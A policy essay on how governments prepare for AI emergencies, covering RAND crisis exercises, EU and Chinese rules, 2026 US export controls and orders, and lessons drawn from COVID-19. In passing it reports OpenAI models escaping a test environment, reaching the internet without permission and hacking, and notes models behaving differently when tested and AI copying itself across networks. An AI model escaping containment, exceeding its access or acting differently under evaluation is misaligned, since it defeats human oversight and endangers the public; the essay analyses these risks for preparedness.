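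Members of Congress might have to write emergency laws, but by mid-2026 campaigners had counted only about 40 of the 535 members (about 7%) who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. In Britain, where ControlAI has briefed many parliamentarians, one member has introduced a bill on superintelligence. A bill takes more commitment than a speech because somebody has to write down what the law would require, but few bills pass without the government's support.

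Counting mentions of superintelligence has also become a worse measure of awareness, because an American politician who uses the word may now be talking about a chatbot. President Trump has tried to rename AI "super intelligence", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

### What rehearsals found missing

RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that advises the American government, has used its "Day After AGI" exercises to test what senior officials might do in an AI emergency. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025), by two RAND researchers, explains why. It argues that American leaders could foresee many of the trends behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult forms those trends might take. The exercises make people work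 through such cases in advance.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one exercise. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis. In the scenario, rogue AI agents had launched a worldwide cyberattack. The players had to work out what it meant for the United States, discuss the options and recommend a response.

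Players who blamed China for the attack advised a very different response from those who blamed terrorists or an AI acting on its own. The government could not have followed all of this advice. If it retaliated against China, for example, it could hardly ask China to help track down copies of the AI. Players therefore wanted a quick way to identify the attacker.

Many of them also thought the country lacked the means to respond. They said that if an AI was behind the attack, it might already have spread too widely to stop. They prioritized three things the government would need beforehand: rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure, and a detailed response plan.

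*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of a second scenario, this one about biology, with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. In it, somebody accidentally releases an AI-designed virus that causes a pandemic, and several governments and armed groups race to get similar weapons. The players' recommendations depended on whether they thought AI made biological weapons somewhat more dangerous or changed the threat completely, and on whether they preferred to restrict AI models or pursue the people likely to misuse them. The capability they most wanted was better disease surveillance and early warning. This would also help in a natural pandemic, so a government could justify paying for it even if it didn't believe the scenario.

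These exercises can't show how likely such attacks are, because RAND decided what would happen in them. They are better evidence about gaps in preparation, as Crimson Contagion was. But RAND has even less power to make anyone fill those gaps than the American health department had.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a separate RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, looked at how governments and companies would detect and contain a loss of control. It found no agreement on which abilities would make an AI dangerous in this way, or on the best warning signs. Detection relied mainly on the companies' own tests and monitoring, and a model may behave differently during tests. There was also no clear threshold at which governments would treat an incident as an emergency.

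The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made similar criticisms in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025). It said that a handful of companies had most of the expertise and that the government was "playing catch-up". It recommended that the government:

- write contingency plans for AI emergencies so that it could change policy quickly;
- hold regular exercises with companies;
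- properly fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's own centre for testing AI models;
- prepare a plan for compulsory testing, to use if voluntary arrangements failed.

CNAS presented all this as a way to protect the AI industry, since the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear power for decades. That argument suits an administration that dislikes regulation, and it also gives companies a reason to support preparation.

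On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment, accessed the internet without permission and carried out hacking. CNAS describes this as the first publicly known incident of its kind, and two CNAS researchers called it a warning shot. A year earlier, Somani and colleagues had found no agreed threshold for this kind of event.

A threshold can be simple to write. A government could require a company to phone a named official within an hour if a model leaves the company's network. If the model had also copied itself onto other people's computers, that official could order the company to stop running it and ask internet providers to block the machines involved. A mistaken phone call would do little harm, so the first threshold could be low. Shutting down a service that millions of people use would need much stronger evidence.

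### Rules written in advance

The European Union has done the most to give itself legal powers in advance. Its executive, the European Commission, proposed the AI Act in 2021, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, before passing it in 2024. Companies that make the most powerful models must assess them for serious dangers and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by testing models, ordering companies to restrict or withdraw them, and fining companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

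Legislators began work on the EU's AI Act because people had warned them about AI. Then ChatGPT was released, and they saw a kind of AI that the first draft had barely covered. More than five years passed between the Commission's proposal and its power to fine companies that make this kind of AI. That is quick compared with the treaties on ozone and climate, but very slow compared with the pace of AI development.

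The Act has two limits in an emergency. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a company could argue that it does not cover an escape like the one OpenAI disclosed. It also sets duties for companies, but a government would still need its own plan to keep hospitals and banks working during an attack.

China has instead added AI to its existing emergency system. Its national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, names AI security among the risks to prepare for, and that April President Xi Jinping called for early-warning and emergency-response systems for AI. Chinese emergency law sorts many kinds of incident into four levels, which help determine how senior the officials in charge will be. This could save time in a crisis, because the chain of command would already exist. But the system would need different criteria for AI, based on what an AI could do next.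 Officials can grade an earthquake by its deaths and damage, but by those measures an AI that had escaped and not yet harmed anyone would score very low.

### Ten days in June

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security, published in the Federal Register. The order directs agencies to protect federal systems against attacks that use AI and to work with companies on security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also calls for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order says that this framework is not a licensing requirement.

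The government had at least planned this order, but *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (Duque, 2026) reports that officials disagreed about how far to go and postponed a signing ceremony in May. Anthropic's Mythos model seems to have influenced the order more than any campaign did. Earlier in the year, the model had demonstrated how good AI was becoming at finding security flaws, and the order deals mainly with cyberattacks.

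Lawyers disagreed about how useful it was. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it contained the beginnings of a workable system but should have been compulsory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, worried that it relied on broad presidential discretion and avoided the usual rulemaking process. Their criticisms are compatible, since Congress could pass a law that makes testing compulsory and limits what officials can demand.

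On 12 June, before anyone had implemented the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Governments normally use export controls to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals. Anthropic had to withdraw both models until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban on foreigners using Fable 5 "chaotic". Two weeks after the ban, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a few government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed under pressure and did not want this to become the "long-term default".

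The export controls and the limits on GPT-5.6 were improvised. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the Biden administration, said that there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts", according to PYMNTS. As an adviser to the other party, he is not a neutral judge, but the sequence of events supports his account. The government announced a voluntary process for reviewing models, and within ten days it was using an unrelated compulsory power. In June, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described the result as case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

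Improvising let the government stop the release of two of the world's most advanced models within days under an existing law, whereas a new law could have taken years. It also showed that Washington was willing to interfere with a leading AI company. But companies could not tell what would make a model acceptable, and RANE argues that such restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

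Controls on releases also come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, so blocking their sale would not have prevented the escape. A government worried about loss of control would need to know what was happening inside companies well before they had a product to release.

### A framework that few people can read

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) also described it as a licensing system in practice, and noted that the public did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Protect Democracy, a campaign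 group, has sued for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

One reason for secrecy is that a full account of what the government tests for might help people misuse a model. But hospitals, electricity companies and state governments would have to deal with the consequences of an AI attack, and they can't prepare for their part in a plan they have never seen. Britain made this mistake when it kept the report on Exercise Cygnus secret, so care homes couldn't learn from what it said about them.

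On 4 October, Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The group somewhat resembles the committee that CNAS had recommended to coordinate agencies, but its stated aims are to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. Trump did not say who would take charge if an AI escaped. Some days before the appointment, he had said that AI companies had signed a voluntary accord, which Fortune describes as effectively letting them police themselves.

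### The weaknesses in encryption

AI companies gave the government one of the clearest warnings of 2026. Over several months, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that their AI was making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause this research, partly because some intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. VandeHei could not confirm that every company paused.

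The NSA disputes part of this account. It says it is not slowing AI down and has pushed back on reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Nobody disputes the discoveries, which OpenAI and Anthropic described in a joint statement on 5 December. They said their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat, and the weaknesses did not affect the newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

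The request to pause, if officials made it, was improvised and depended on the companies' goodwill. The rest of the response used plans that already existed. Governments had spent ten years choosing and testing new encryption because of quantum computers, so the NSA could tell organisations to install it sooner. The NSA issued its public warning in early December, earlier than the companies had expected, and followed it with specific guidelines.

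Mosca's rule shows why speed matters. The agency in the earlier example must keep its messages secret for ten years. The table shows which messages sent with the old encryption someone could read before those ten years are over.

| Old encryption breaks after | Replacement takes 5 years | Replacement takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | None | None |
| 12 years | Those sent in the last three years | None |
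| 8 years | All | All |

If AI brings the break forward from 15 years to 12, the agency can still protect everything by working faster. If the break comes after eight years, even a message sent today would become readable two years too early. Faster replacement would still protect all the messages sent after the change, but the agency could not protect those that spies had already copied.

This case supports the view that officials act once someone tells them, but the companies had unusual advantages. They knew more about the problem than anyone else and were reporting their own results. They told an agency whose job includes protecting government communications, and a remedy was ready. Someone warning about loss of control usually has none of these advantages.

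VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He describes this as something like a secret system of regulation. If he is right, the American government is better prepared than its published documents suggest, but outsiders cannot check how good its tests are or whether it has a plan for a model that fails them.

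### What prompted each action

| Action | Planned or improvised | What seems to have prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Planned over several years | Warnings, then ChatGPT |
| AI in China's emergency plan | Planned, with little public detail | Probably warnings |
| American order of 2 June | Planned, with the main details left for later | Mythos's ability to find security flaws |
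| Export controls on Anthropic | Improvised, using an existing power | The new models' abilities |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 | Improvised | The new model's abilities |
| Reported request to pause research on encryption | Improvised | A private warning backed by results |
| Faster change of encryption | Planned because of quantum computers, then sped up | The same warning |

In 2026 the American government moved most quickly when a company had built something that alarmed it. That fits the local officials' change of mind after ChatGPT. A demonstration can push officials to act somewhat as a disaster does, without the deaths, and they find it harder to dismiss than a forecast. But they tend to respond to the particular ability they have seen. The June order dealt mainly with cyberattacks because Mythos was good at finding security flaws. An AI might become hard to control without any such demonstration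 beforehand, or only the company that made it might see one.

Seven cases are too few to be sure of this, and earlier warnings may have helped officials understand what they were seeing. Without them, the White House might have treated Mythos as an ordinary product launch.

### The companies' own rehearsals

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately planning for the aftermath of a disaster. They expect it would most likely be a large cyberattack that cuts people off from their banks, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi in October that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it holds exercises on a range of possible scenarios but does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

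Curi mentions a recent case that shows how much damage one person can do. A hacker allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers in South Korea, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code to help find places to sell it. A far larger attack, such as one that shut down a country's payments, could start in much the same way.

Much of the companies' planning is political. They expect the public to turn against them, and they assume Democrats would try to restrict AI quickly. Executives believe Congress will not pass regulation now, so they are racing to educate its members and influence the laws it might pass after a catastrophe. Proposals already include a ban on superintelligence, a pause in advanced development, and a mandatory "kill switch" for advanced AI. The kill switch has support from both parties and some companies, but experts doubt that anyone could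 turn off every AI system, since people can already download many models and run them on their own computers.

It makes sense to have proposals ready, because a frightened Congress would probably use a text that had already been written, as Parliament did with the bill drafted after Cygnus. If the only detailed drafts came from the companies whose products had caused the disaster, those drafts would probably protect the companies. Contingency plans written by the government itself, as CNAS proposes, would help prevent this, and so would drafts from independent experts.

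The companies have an interest in shaping these laws, but their planning is also evidence that they take the danger seriously. Executives who privately thought the risk was only marketing would have little reason to rehearse for it. Their forecast of a major event within a year deserves more caution. They know their own systems well, but they have no track record of predicting such events, and people who spend their days planning for a disaster may overestimate how likely it is.

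### Is Britain ready?

In July 2026 the British government's science office published five scenarios for the future of AI, which officials can use to test whether their policies would still work (Aldane, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*). Using several scenarios should make it less likely that the real event falls between them, as COVID-19 fell between earlier scenarios. But a department that finds that a policy would fail in three of the five scenarios still has to change the policy, pay for the change and decide who would act.

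Britain has more technical expertise than most countries. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, employs specialists who test advanced models, often before release. But the institute depends on access to American companies' models, and the export controls of June showed that the American government can cut off foreign users with little notice. If the unpublished American framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments, British officials could lose their best source of early warning. Britain's plan therefore has to cover the possibility that its experts cannot examine the system causing the trouble.

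In December 2026, the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Britain is run, still saw more for the government to do to prepare for AI. Its *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* discusses what Andy Burnham's government can do about the risks. *Is Burnham ready for the rise of AI?*, an episode of its podcast, covers the harder question of how much any leader could do to prepare for another shock from AI. Burnham cannot switch off a model running in an American data centre, but he could decide which minister would lead if an AI attack stopped bank payments, and have hospitals practise working without their computers. Neither step would need US permission or an accurate forecast of what AI will do next.

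## Whether COVID-19 shows how governments would react to dangers from AI

No government has faced an AI disaster on the scale of a pandemic, so predictions of how one would react have to draw on other dangers. COVID-19 is an appealing comparison because it is recent and tested almost every government at once. Two AI safety researchers drew pessimistic lessons from it. In 2020, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind argued that even if AI develops gradually, governments may waste the extra time. In 2022, Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, argued that even a frightening AI accident would probably change little.

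### Krakovna's argument

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), Krakovna used the researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, roughly six times as fast as today. Many people find the idea of a slow takeoff reassuring, but it would still be very fast by ordinary standards.

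Her argument has five steps:

1. A slow takeoff would give governments experience with weaker AI, warning signs, and time to agree that there is a serious problem.
2. COVID-19 gave them all of these.
3. Most governments did not use them in time.
4. The danger from advanced AI is harder to see and understand than a pandemic, so governments are unlikely to do better.
5. Unless institutions improve, a slow takeoff may therefore not be much safer than a fast one.

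Governments had experience from SARS, but its lessons did not carry over well to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western countries also had at least a month of warning, while the virus spread in China, in which to buy protective equipment and expand testing. Agreement about the danger came late, and people were still calling the virus "just like the flu" in March 2020. Krakovna noted that anyone who wanted to act before most people agreed looked panicky, while those who dismissed the danger looked prudent. She expected the same with AI, because people can dismiss each advance as not being real AI.

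The official inquiries later supported much of her account of 2020. Taiwan and South Korea are the obvious exceptions, but they are less reassuring about AI than about another pandemic, because a well-prepared country can control a virus within its own borders, but South Korea's government, however careful, cannot stop a company in California from losing control of its AI. How the United States behaves matters much more, and it did badly in 2020.

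One reader objected that the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff, since the virus appeared suddenly, and that the effects of useful AI would be as obvious as cars are to anyone who goes outside. Krakovna replied that if every home had a robot, some people would worry more, while others would say their own robot showed no sign of trying to take over the world. She partly agreed about timing. She thought the response in early 2020 was the better guide to a takeoff lasting months, while preparations before 2020 were the better guide to one lasting years.

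That distinction strengthens her case. Governments might be excused for responding badly to a new virus within ten weeks, but Britain had almost 17 years after SARS to write a plan for a larger outbreak of a similar disease, and it never did. Krakovna, however, called her post "fairly speculative" and said the pandemic had only slightly changed her view of the risk from AI.

### Shah's replies

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that governments had handled COVID-19 worse than they could have. But he thought AI would differ in important ways, including how much time governments would have to respond. Most governments took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for the virus but would be quick enough if they had years to decide.

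Some arithmetic supports him. In March 2020, infections were doubling every three or four days, a rate at which they would grow more than 100,000-fold during a two-month delay. If a dangerous AI ability doubled every six months instead, it would grow by only about 26% in that time. But governments took two months just to issue emergency orders, and laws take much longer. The EU's AI Act, for example, took more than five years to become enforceable for the most powerful models. Over five years, the same ability would double ten times and grow about 1,000-fold.

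Shah also pointed out that slow change has a disadvantage, because governments may never feel they are in a crisis. They finally acted in March 2020 because hospitals were filling up. Warning signs from AI might prompt some action, but none aimed at the worst dangers.

Shah expected AI to involve fewer surprises than the pandemic did. The effects of AI systems will change greatly as they become more powerful, but he thought the underlying reasons they go wrong would stay much the same, so researchers could study these in weaker systems. The pandemic, by contrast, created unfamiliar problems. In an ordinary epidemic, a country short of masks can buy them from a country without the disease, but in 2020 every country needed masks at once.

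Krakovna answered that anyone expecting a worldwide respiratory disease could have predicted a shortage of protective equipment. She was right, since the American exercise Crimson Contagion had found this problem in 2019. Another reader argued that most of the failures in 2020 were simple and well understood. Shah conceded that governments had failed even at known problems, so novelty could not explain their poor performance, but he stood by his other replies.

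Shah conceded only the point about COVID-19, and he could still be right that AI's problems will be familiar by the time they become dangerous. One reader doubted this, suggesting that an AI might learn to value "humans", then come to understand the world in terms of atoms and no longer have a clear idea of what it is supposed to value. Shah predicted that this would either not be a problem or show up in systems less capable than people. The disagreement is hard to settle in advance, especially because models may behave differently when they detect a test.

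Shah's last reply was that governments can't stop new diseases from appearing, so they have to limit the damage, but companies can decide not to build or release an AI system that might be dangerous. Krakovna objected that people can prevent some pandemics, for instance by having less contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. Shah accepted this but thought such measures could only make pandemics rarer.

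Shah and Krakovna agreed on more than this exchange suggests. Shah said he would be pessimistic if the plan were to notice failures in powerful AI systems and then quickly mobilise governments. He was more hopeful because he expected people to fix the problems earlier, in weaker systems. COVID-19 is poor evidence about whether that will happen, since AI researchers and companies, rather than governments, would do most of the fixing.

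A later post, *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, took the whole pandemic into account and reached a milder conclusion. It argued that the middling outcome usually happens, so people should expect partial, improvised solutions rather than a ban on AGI or total failure. A reader asked what would happen if humanity died in the middling outcome too. The world survived a middling response to COVID-19 because the virus killed only a small share of the people it infected, but nobody knows how many mistakes humanity could make with a superintelligent AI and still survive.

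### Would a warning shot help?

Soares had advised people worried about AI to treat pandemic policy as practice. His test case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus or other germ in ways that can make it more dangerous, often to learn how it might evolve. Some people suspect that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Whether or not it did, *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022) argues that a pandemic costing trillions of dollars should have been enough to get the riskiest experiments banned.

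A ban also looked easy to Soares, because he thought only a few researchers wanted to do this work, mostly with public money. Yet campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". AI is a harder problem, because it has enormous commercial interests behind it and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract, so he saw little reason to expect success there. He had some sympathy for the idea that sensible advisers would have more influence once they were older and more senior, but he doubted that advisers make much difference.

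The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that governments are large and inconsistent, so one can fail at an easy task and still manage a harder one. He called COVID-19 "just one example" and put the chance of governments acting sensibly on AGI at perhaps 10%. Other readers looked for successes. The slow spread of nuclear weapons is a good example, because countries have much stronger reasons to want a bomb than to want dangerous virus experiments. Someone answered that the two superpowers both wanted to stop the spread and could pressure smaller countries. Governments also repaired their computers before 2000 and found nearly all the large asteroids near Earth, but hardly anyone stood to lose from either effort.

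Kaj Sotala recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's finding that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them", with chemical weapons, CFCs and human cloning as examples. This rule is more discouraging for people who want to restrict AI than Soares's example, because so many people want AI. But it doesn't solve his puzzle, since few people wanted gain-of-function research either, so it should have been easy to ban.

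A warning shot helps only if people agree on what the warning was about, and perhaps most officials did not see COVID-19 as one. Fabian Schimpf pointed out that if the virus came from animals, as the official account held, the pandemic was no reason to ban laboratory work. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, replied that governments were also neglecting vaccine research, which would help whatever the virus's origin. Another reader expected people to dismiss an AI accident as the fault of one bad chief executive.

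Other readers, including Shah, thought Soares was looking at the wrong audience. They hoped a warning shot would mainly persuade AI companies, which could move staff to safety work without waiting for a law. Two of them made rough estimates:

| | Thomas Larsen | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning shot | Under 10% | 75% |
| What must follow | More work on safety (80%), and enough of it to succeed (70%) | A good plan (50%), the influence to carry it out (35%), and a plan that prevents catastrophe (5%) |
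| Chance that all of it happens | Under 6% | 0.7% |
| Chance if a warning shot has occurred | 56% | 0.9% |

The last row, calculated from their figures, shows how much they disagreed. Larsen thought a warning shot was unlikely but would probably work, while Lifland thought one was likely but would achieve very little. They wrote quickly and answered slightly different questions. Larsen expected warning shots to be rare, so he probably wasn't thinking of anything as mild as the 2026 escape of OpenAI's models.

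### What governments did about the next pandemic

Soares's argument depends on a factual claim about how governments responded to COVID-19, and by late 2026 there is four more years of evidence.

The clearest failure was in funding preparation. President Joe Biden's Build Back Better plan originally included about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, roughly what the pandemic had cost the world every two days. None of that money remained when the plan became the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022, although Congress approved much smaller sums elsewhere. Few voters had demanded the funding, and the administration could probably have pressed harder to save it. Everyone involved had just lived through a pandemic, so ignorance of the danger does not plausibly explain the failure.

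The United States eventually restricted gain-of-function research. It had paused funding for some of these experiments in 2014 but later lifted the pause, and a Senate bill to permanently stop them stalled in 2021. In May 2025 President Trump ordered that new restrictions be issued within months. Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed by September with no new policy. The administration released the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) in July 2026, six and a half years after the outbreak in Wuhan.

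The policy bans federal funding for research that is likely to make a germ or toxin more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. An independent board must review borderline projects before they receive money. Researchers who find they may have done such work by accident must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), called the policy the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

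The policy is a substantial step, but it falls well short of the global ban Soares had in mind. It encourages other countries to stop this research but cannot make them, and the government acknowledges that it needs a new law to stop privately funded work in the United States. It also allows scientists to design dangerous germs on a computer, unless the work involves a country or organisation on a list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that a group of officials will monitor the use of AI in biology instead.

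Scientists disagree about whether the U.S. policy on high-risk life sciences research makes anyone safer. Even some who wanted tighter rules feared that the policy's vague wording would confuse researchers, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. NIH told researchers that any work flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until the agency had worked out detailed rules (NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)).

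The ban seems to have happened more because the officials changed than because a campaign persuaded the old ones. Bhattacharya had already promised stricter oversight at his confirmation hearing. This somewhat supports the idea that policy depends on who holds senior posts, which Soares had been reluctant to rely on. But the new officials did not always do what pandemic experts wanted. In August 2025 the health department cancelled 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million, although the first COVID-19 vaccines had used this technology. In October 2026 NIH revived a research network on emerging diseases but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife, which researchers said was at odds with its purpose (SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026)). This restriction will make it harder to anticipate a pandemic that starts in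 animals.

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter asking lawmakers to make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, because AI might help someone without expert knowledge build a biological weapon. In November, NIH issued guidance that will require the researchers it funds to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a new national screening policy. The deadline is July 2027, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate: Regulatory and Policy Changes*. Like the gain-of-function policy, the guidance relies on the government's power over its own grants, and it is not the law the letter asked for.

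International cooperation has been slower. On 20 May 2025, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement that WHO describes as legally binding. But no country can sign or ratify it until all members agree on an annex about sharing dangerous germs and the vaccines and drugs developed from them. WHO (2026) announced in May that negotiators needed more time. By then Trump had ordered the United States to leave WHO.

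A session in September also ended without consensus. Some delegations saw no reason to rush because so much was at stake, Ramakrishnan reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network. One of the agreement's architects took the opposite view in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). The countries now hope to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). That would be more than seven years after WHO declared the emergency, and each country would still have to ratify the agreement.

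Britain has done more, though not always what Hallett asked for. She said the most important of the ten recommendations in her first report was an independent statutory body to oversee preparation for emergencies. Ministers accepted the report "broadly" but did not agree to create that body (Markson 2025, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). She also wanted the Cabinet Office to take over from the system in which one department leads on each kind of emergency (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry Recommendations*), but the government's later plans still divide the work between the Cabinet Office and a lead department.

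Outsiders can now follow some of this work. The UK government tracks its commitments on a public dashboard, including its response to the 19 recommendations in Hallett's second report. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) reported "strong progress" in July. After Exercise Cygnus, by contrast, few people outside government could have known that the work had stalled. But governments still assess their own progress, as the health department did after Cygnus. A group of bereaved families launched its own tracker in September 2026, explaining in *Why we’ve launched the Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* that an inquiry matters only if it leads to change.

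Soares was therefore too pessimistic about what one government could do alone, but mostly right about everything else. Governments made progress where a president or minister could give an order that cost little, but did much worse when they had to spend billions of dollars or get other countries to agree. After a serious AI accident, new American rules would be more likely than the treaty that many campaigners against superintelligence want.

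### How the two dangers differ

COVID-19 and advanced AI differ in ways that could make governments react better or worse.

| | COVID-19 | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of growth | Infections doubled every three or four days | Abilities grow over months or years, but an attack could spread within hours |
| Visibility of harm | Daily counts of deaths | Useful products, with the worst harm still hypothetical |
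| Who profits from the hazard | Almost nobody | Companies, investors, users and governments |
| Who can stop it | Almost everyone has to change their behaviour | A few companies and chip makers, at least at first |
| Past experience | Many epidemics and decades of vaccine research | A few incidents |

AI is developing more slowly than COVID-19 spread, which should help governments. When the US government blocked two Anthropic models in June 2026, it moved faster than most governments did in early 2020. That counts against the fear that governments will always react late, although officials were improvising. But even if AI advances slowly overall, it could cause several emergencies that each develop faster than a pandemic. If an AI attacked the banks or copied itself across the internet, governments might have only hours to respond.

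Krakovna expected governments to find the danger from AI harder to see than the danger from COVID-19. So far this has been only partly true. Mythos prompted American officials to act without a disaster, but they already understood hacking. Loss of control over AI may be easier to miss. The public learned that OpenAI's models had escaped because the company disclosed it, whereas no company could have hidden the crisis in northern Italy's hospitals in March 2020.

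Profit probably makes AI a harder problem than COVID-19, as Soares argued. No industry wanted the virus to spread, although many businesses opposed lockdowns. Some of his readers hoped that governments would take AI more seriously than pandemics because it affects national security. Others replied that security concerns would only encourage governments to race, and the talk in Washington of beating China supports that view. Commercial interests did not prevent the restrictions of June 2026, but Anthropic's models were back on sale after 19 days, and no government has agreed to stop the development of superintelligence.

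The people who could stop AI are easier to find than the people who could stop COVID-19. In 2020 governments had to persuade or force billions of people to stay at home, but only a few companies can build the most advanced AI models, and they depend on chips whose production relies on a handful of countries. One reader of Soares's post thought a few governments could therefore control much of what happens without the whole world's agreement. Anthropic's withdrawal of its models after a single American order supports this. But the United States holds most of this advantage, and it disappears once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, because such a model, like a virus that has spread around the world, is almost impossible to get rid of.

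Governments have much less experience of AI disasters than of epidemics, which should make them slower to react. But small accidents could teach them, as MERS taught South Korea. A commenter under Krakovna's post, apparently Krakovna herself, later criticised Britain's delay over the Alpha variant but thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron. Some of the faster measures were useless, such as travel bans in countries where Omicron was already spreading. The commenter still found some hope in the faster reactions, at least for warning signs that resemble earlier ones.

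Governments may prepare mainly for one kind of danger from AI. The order that followed Mythos dealt mostly with cyberattacks, much as Britain's planners had prepared for another influenza pandemic. Seven weeks after the order, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped.
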